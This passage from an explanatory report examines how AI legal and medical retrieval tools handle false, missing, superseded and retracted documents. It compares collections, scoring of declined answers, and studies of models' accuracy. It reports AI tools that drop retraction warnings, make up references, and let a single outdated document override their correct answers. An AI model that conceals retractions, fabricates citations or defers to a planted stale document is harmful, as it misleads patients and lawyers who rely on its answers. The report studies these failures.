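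An out-of-date knowledge graph might also flag correct new information as an error, and a graph built using a fraudulent trial would confirm that trial's result.

Checking an answer against its source can catch misreadings like the one of *Bragg*, but it can't detect a false document, so an answer that accurately repeats a paper on bixonimania would pass. Users could easily misunderstand a label such as "verified" on that answer, because the software has checked only that the answer matches the paper.

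Combining defenses helps when they fail for different reasons. If expert reading missed 20% of false documents and the fact check missed 8% of the resulting answers, only 1.6% would get past both, assuming their mistakes were independent. As in double keying, the mistakes are often related; for example, the experts and the database builders may have trusted the same fraudulent trial.

Approving each version of an important official page, instead of the whole site, would be a sensible addition. Software can keep the old text, highlight changes and send any that affect medical advice to an editor, who compares them with advice from other countries' health agencies and professional societies. The software would flag both the new Wegovy dose and the CDC's new statement on autism. An editor who looked at the evidence could approve the dose within minutes and hold back the statement.

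## Missing and out-of-date documents

A collection that contains nothing false can still lead to wrong answers if it lacks the document a user needs or holds an old version of it. Human checking tends to reduce coverage, because editors can check only so many documents. It may help most with keeping documents up to date, because somebody has to notice when a court overrules a case or a journal retracts a paper.

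### What Legora's collection leaves out

Legora, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, announced a collection of US law in 2026. It says it updates the cases every 24 hours and manually verifies each one by double keying. It gives no error rate and doesn't explain how it applies the method to so many cases. Its rival Midpage holds more than 14 million opinions, according to LawNext (2026). If Legora had half as many, averaging five pages each, double keying them all at $1.50 a page would cost over $50 million. Legora may therefore key only samples or selected parts of each case.

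Legora also publishes a detailed list of what the collection lacks. The table matches some of the gaps with questions that lawyers might ask.

| Missing at launch | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Federal appeals decisions before 1924 | Did the appeals court uphold Judge Learned Hand's 1911 ruling allowing a patent on purified adrenaline? |
| State appellate decisions before 1950 | What exactly did New York's highest court say about unforeseeable injuries in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928)? |
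| Unpublished opinions before 2008 | How did this judge rule on similar evidence in 2005? |
| Most trial-court opinions | How do local judges treat tenants who withhold rent over repairs? |
| Earlier versions of statutes | Which wage law applied to a worker dismissed in 2019? |
| Local court rules | How long may a brief be in this court? |

The first three gaps probably matter less than they seem to. Courts have discussed *Palsgraf* many times since 1950, so a system could explain its rule from a later opinion, though it couldn't check a quotation against the original. Federal appeals courts may also restrict the citation of unpublished opinions from before 2007. The lack of trial-court opinions and local rules is more serious for ordinary clients, since most eviction cases never reach an appeals court. The formula in the first section defines coverage as a share of real questions, so a list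 of dates isn't enough to calculate it.

Midpage has different gaps. It stores earlier versions of statutes and regulations, including 39 versions of one West Virginia wage regulation, but in July 2026 it was still working on the codes of Georgia, Tennessee, Mississippi and Arkansas. LawNext reports that LexisNexis is the only publisher of some states' official codes, so Midpage was rebuilding those codes from the acts that the legislatures had passed. In Georgia's case, the obstacle was control of the text, not the cost of checking it. Midpage was therefore the better source for an old West Virginia wage rule, and Legora was better for a current Georgia statute.

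### What a system does when the answer is missing

Suppose a lawyer asks about the 2019 wage law and the collection has only the current one. The system can decline to answer, answer from what the model learned in training, or treat the nearest document, the current law, as if it had applied in 2019. The lawyer may easily miss that last error because the citation is genuine and the law is in force.

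Tests differ in how they score refusals and guesses from memory. A simple accuracy score gives a refusal no credit, the same as a wrong answer, but gives a lucky guess full credit.

In the invented example below, three tools search a collection that contains the answers to 80 of 100 questions. Each tool gets 76 of those right and 4 wrong, so they differ only in how they handle the other 20. The last column shows a score that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

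| When the answer is missing, the tool | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76% | 95% | 72 |
| Answers from memory | 84 | 16 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 68 |
| Uses the nearest document | 78 | 22 | 0 | 78% | 78% | 56 |

The tool that declines to answer ranks last on the first measure but best on the other two. It scores higher than the tool that answers from memory whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than two-thirds of a point.

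In real results, too, the ranking of models can depend on whether "I don't know" responses are counted. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed, with "I don't know" as an option. GPT-4o answered 45% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, 55%. But GPT-4o chose "I don't know" 37% of the time and Llama only 6%. When those responses are excluded, GPT-4o's accuracy is 71% and Llama's is 58%.

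*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German statutes that had changed. Using the same collection and search method, Claude Opus 4.5 got the outcome right on 62 of 84 questions that each involved several provisions, and GPT-5.2 on 48. GPT-5.2 declined 20 questions and Claude none, so of the questions they answered, GPT-5.2 got 75% right and Claude 74%. UpToDate Expert AI's score at NYU, where it refused 19% of questions, also depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers.

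Leaving declined answers out of the score rewards a tool for declining every hard question. A fair report gives the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

Guesses from memory can also make a model look better informed than it is. Without documents, GPT-5.1 answered all 115 questions that Prior and colleagues asked about recent changes in the law. It reached the right outcome on 40% of them but never earned full marks for legal reasoning. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of those right.

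### How editors track changes

Lawyers track changes mainly with citators, such as Westlaw's KeyCite and LexisNexis's Shepard's, which record how later decisions have treated each earlier one. When a court overrules a case, the publisher adds that fact to the older case's record.

Software can find citations. Midpage counts more than 111 million links between opinions. But a link shows only that one case cites another. A person or a model has to read the later opinion to determine whether the court followed, distinguished or overruled the earlier case, and on which point. Legora's announcement doesn't mention a citator.

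Medical societies usually update a guideline by publishing a new edition, which can take years. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a German-language guideline on a group of lymphomas. Work on replacing the 2021 version began in February 2024, and the new version appeared in October 2025. In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on treating chronic hepatitis B.

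Even the latest edition of a guideline can lag behind the evidence. In the months before an update, a system limited to guidelines would miss a major new trial, while one that also searched journals and regulators' sites might find it.

The conclusions of medical reviews change fairly often. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The conclusion had changed for 512 of them, or a third.

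### Superseded guidelines and laws in AI answers

Models often reproduce outdated advice from their training data. In the test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation 15% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 17% of the time. Medical training made little difference for small models. MedGemma 4B chose the old recommendation 25% of the time, compared with 23% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model it was built on.

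Vladika and colleagues report higher rates for older models. On the 512 questions with changed conclusions, six general models gave the outdated answer 32–41% of the time, and two models with extra training on biomedical papers did so about 37% of the time. However, each question had only three possible answers, so a model choosing at random would pick the outdated one about 33% of the time. The models did badly, but the results are weak evidence that they had memorized the old conclusions.

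Giving a model the new guideline usually helps a great deal. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the WHO published its hepatitis B update, on five cases where the old and new advice differed. GPT-4's answers agreed with the new guideline 51% of the time from memory and 91% of the time when it was given the text.

Finding the new version is harder when the old one is still in the collection. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. The two versions are almost identical, so a search by similarity of meaning ranks them about equally.

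An outdated document can override correct knowledge a model already has. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 rules and pieces of advice that had been reversed, including 87 in medicine and 100 in law. They asked models about each one, first without documents and then with an outdated one. With no instruction to trust the document, it overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With an instruction to follow the document over the model's own knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

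GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document, apparently under the same instruction. This partly measures the model's obedience to that instruction, but developers of tools with approved sources often give similar instructions.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a remedy that works much like a citator. For 50 reversals, they changed only the date of the question, so that the old document's advice was valid at one date and superseded at the other. The dates alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer for all 50 reversals, and a large Llama model did so for 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. This is good evidence for giving the model the citator's record along with the case, although the test had only two answer options and the researchers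 supplied the correct end date.

Some legal questions have to be answered from an old version of the law. In March 2020, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million for many companies. The cap is now €1.5 million, but a claim over a 2020 audit falls under the old cap. Prior and colleagues compared three ways for an AI system to answer such questions: from memory, with web search, and with a collection of dated statutes that the system filtered to the versions in force at the time. The table shows the share of correct outcomes.

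| Questions and model | Memory | Web search | Dated collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent changes, GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Recent changes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Older versions, GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older versions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| Older versions, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

The dated collection beat web search every time, by 10 to 37 points. As in the neurology experiment, though, the questions came from the collection itself, so it was certain to contain the answers. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter. Web search did especially badly on questions about events before late 2014, probably because search engines favor current versions of statutes.

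Adding sources doesn't always help. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of research tools, and one raised its accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points while the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure they examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search had added other documents that may have conflicted with it.

### Retracted papers

AI tools often miss retractions, even though these should be easier to handle than superseded guidelines, because journals publish a notice for each one and Retraction Watch keeps a database of them.

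In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. The last three tools in the table are products for researchers.

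| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

Labenbacher and colleagues analyzed OpenEvidence separately and found that it did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions. They suggest that several research tools rely on databases that developers don't regularly synchronize with PubMed or publishers' records. They couldn't confirm this, and 15 papers are too few to rank tools with similar scores. Still, limiting a collection to scientific papers didn't protect against retracted ones.

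Models do worse without web access. Thelwall (2026, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models wrongly described 82–88% of the papers as not retracted. Some of these errors may be due to a misunderstanding of the task, since the models often replied that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

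Users rarely ask about retractions. In an earlier study by Thelwall's team, ChatGPT assessed the quality of 217 retracted or disputed papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned the problems, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both figures). Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 answers, so its low count doesn't show that it performed well. The questions pointed directly to the retracted papers, so the important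 failure was leaving out the warning.

An AI tool may fail to warn the user that a paper was retracted, even when it has the retraction notice. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search in Elicit, an AI research tool, where the full text of a paper had the word "RETRACTED" throughout but the summary left it out. Developers could prevent many such cases by checking every cited paper against a retraction database just before showing the answer.

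### How quickly a correction takes effect

A correction has two parts: the new information has to become available, and the old information has to stop influencing answers.

| System | When new information becomes available | When the old information stops causing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model without search | When the developer releases a newly trained model | Possibly not even then, if older text still outweighs the new |
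| Licensed collection | Within hours or days for new cases and statutes, but later for edited entries | When an editor removes or marks the old document |
| Live web search | When the search engine lists the new page | When other sites update their copies, or the model ignores them |

Licensed legal collections can add new documents quickly. Legora promises new cases within a day. Midpage adds them several times a day and rescans statutes weekly, so a change to a statute takes three or four days to appear on average. But even in a collection that updates daily, adding a decision that overrules an older case doesn't mark the older case as overruled, which is the most important part of the correction.

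Removing a claim from a trained model is much harder. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested ways to remove claims that came from 91 retracted papers. They trained a model not to give the old answers to one set of questions, then tested it on different questions about the same claims. For OLMo 3 7B, one method cut exact matches with the old answers from 88% to 45% on the first set but only from 85% to 78% on the second, so it had mostly changed the answers to particular questions rather than removed the claims.

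Another method worked better on Llama 3 8B, reducing matches on the second set from 76% to 13%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65% to 51%. A hospital that learns of a retraction today would do better to correct its retrieval corpus and check the model's answers than to wait for a method that can safely edit the model.

### Languages and countries with little checked material

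The collections from Legora and Midpage cover the United States, a rich country with a large market for legal databases. Legora's collection still lacks material from Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories. Companies have less reason to invest in such collections for smaller markets.

Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes. Prior and colleagues built their dated collection from buzer.de, a privately run website with unofficial texts. Their successful "curated" collection therefore depended on a web source, which they made useful by recording when each version was in force.

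Brazilian Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers, but developers of training corpora still rely mainly on the web. *Manacá-1B* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes its 20-billion-token corpus as fully curated, meaning that the researchers selected openly licensed sources and cleaned them with software. FineWeb-Edu, the filtered English corpus, is about 65 times as large. About 73% of the Brazilian corpus is web text, 24% is legal and legislative documents and 3% is Wikipedia. Without the web text, it would have about 5 billion tokens, most of them legal. Web text can also be badly skewed towards certain topics, as the Alice AI team found with Russian law.

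Where no verified collection exists, a model can either search the web or answer from memory. Suppose a model answers half of the questions in some language correctly from memory and reads 90% of pages correctly. By the formula in the first section, searching helps only if more than about 56% of the pages it finds are right.

Using another country's verified collection is risky for anything that depends on local rules. For ten weeks in 2026, the correct maximum dose of Wegovy for a British patient was three times that for an American. A health ministry with a small budget could start with its own drug labels and treatment guidelines, record when each took effect, and let the system search the web for everything else, with a clear warning.
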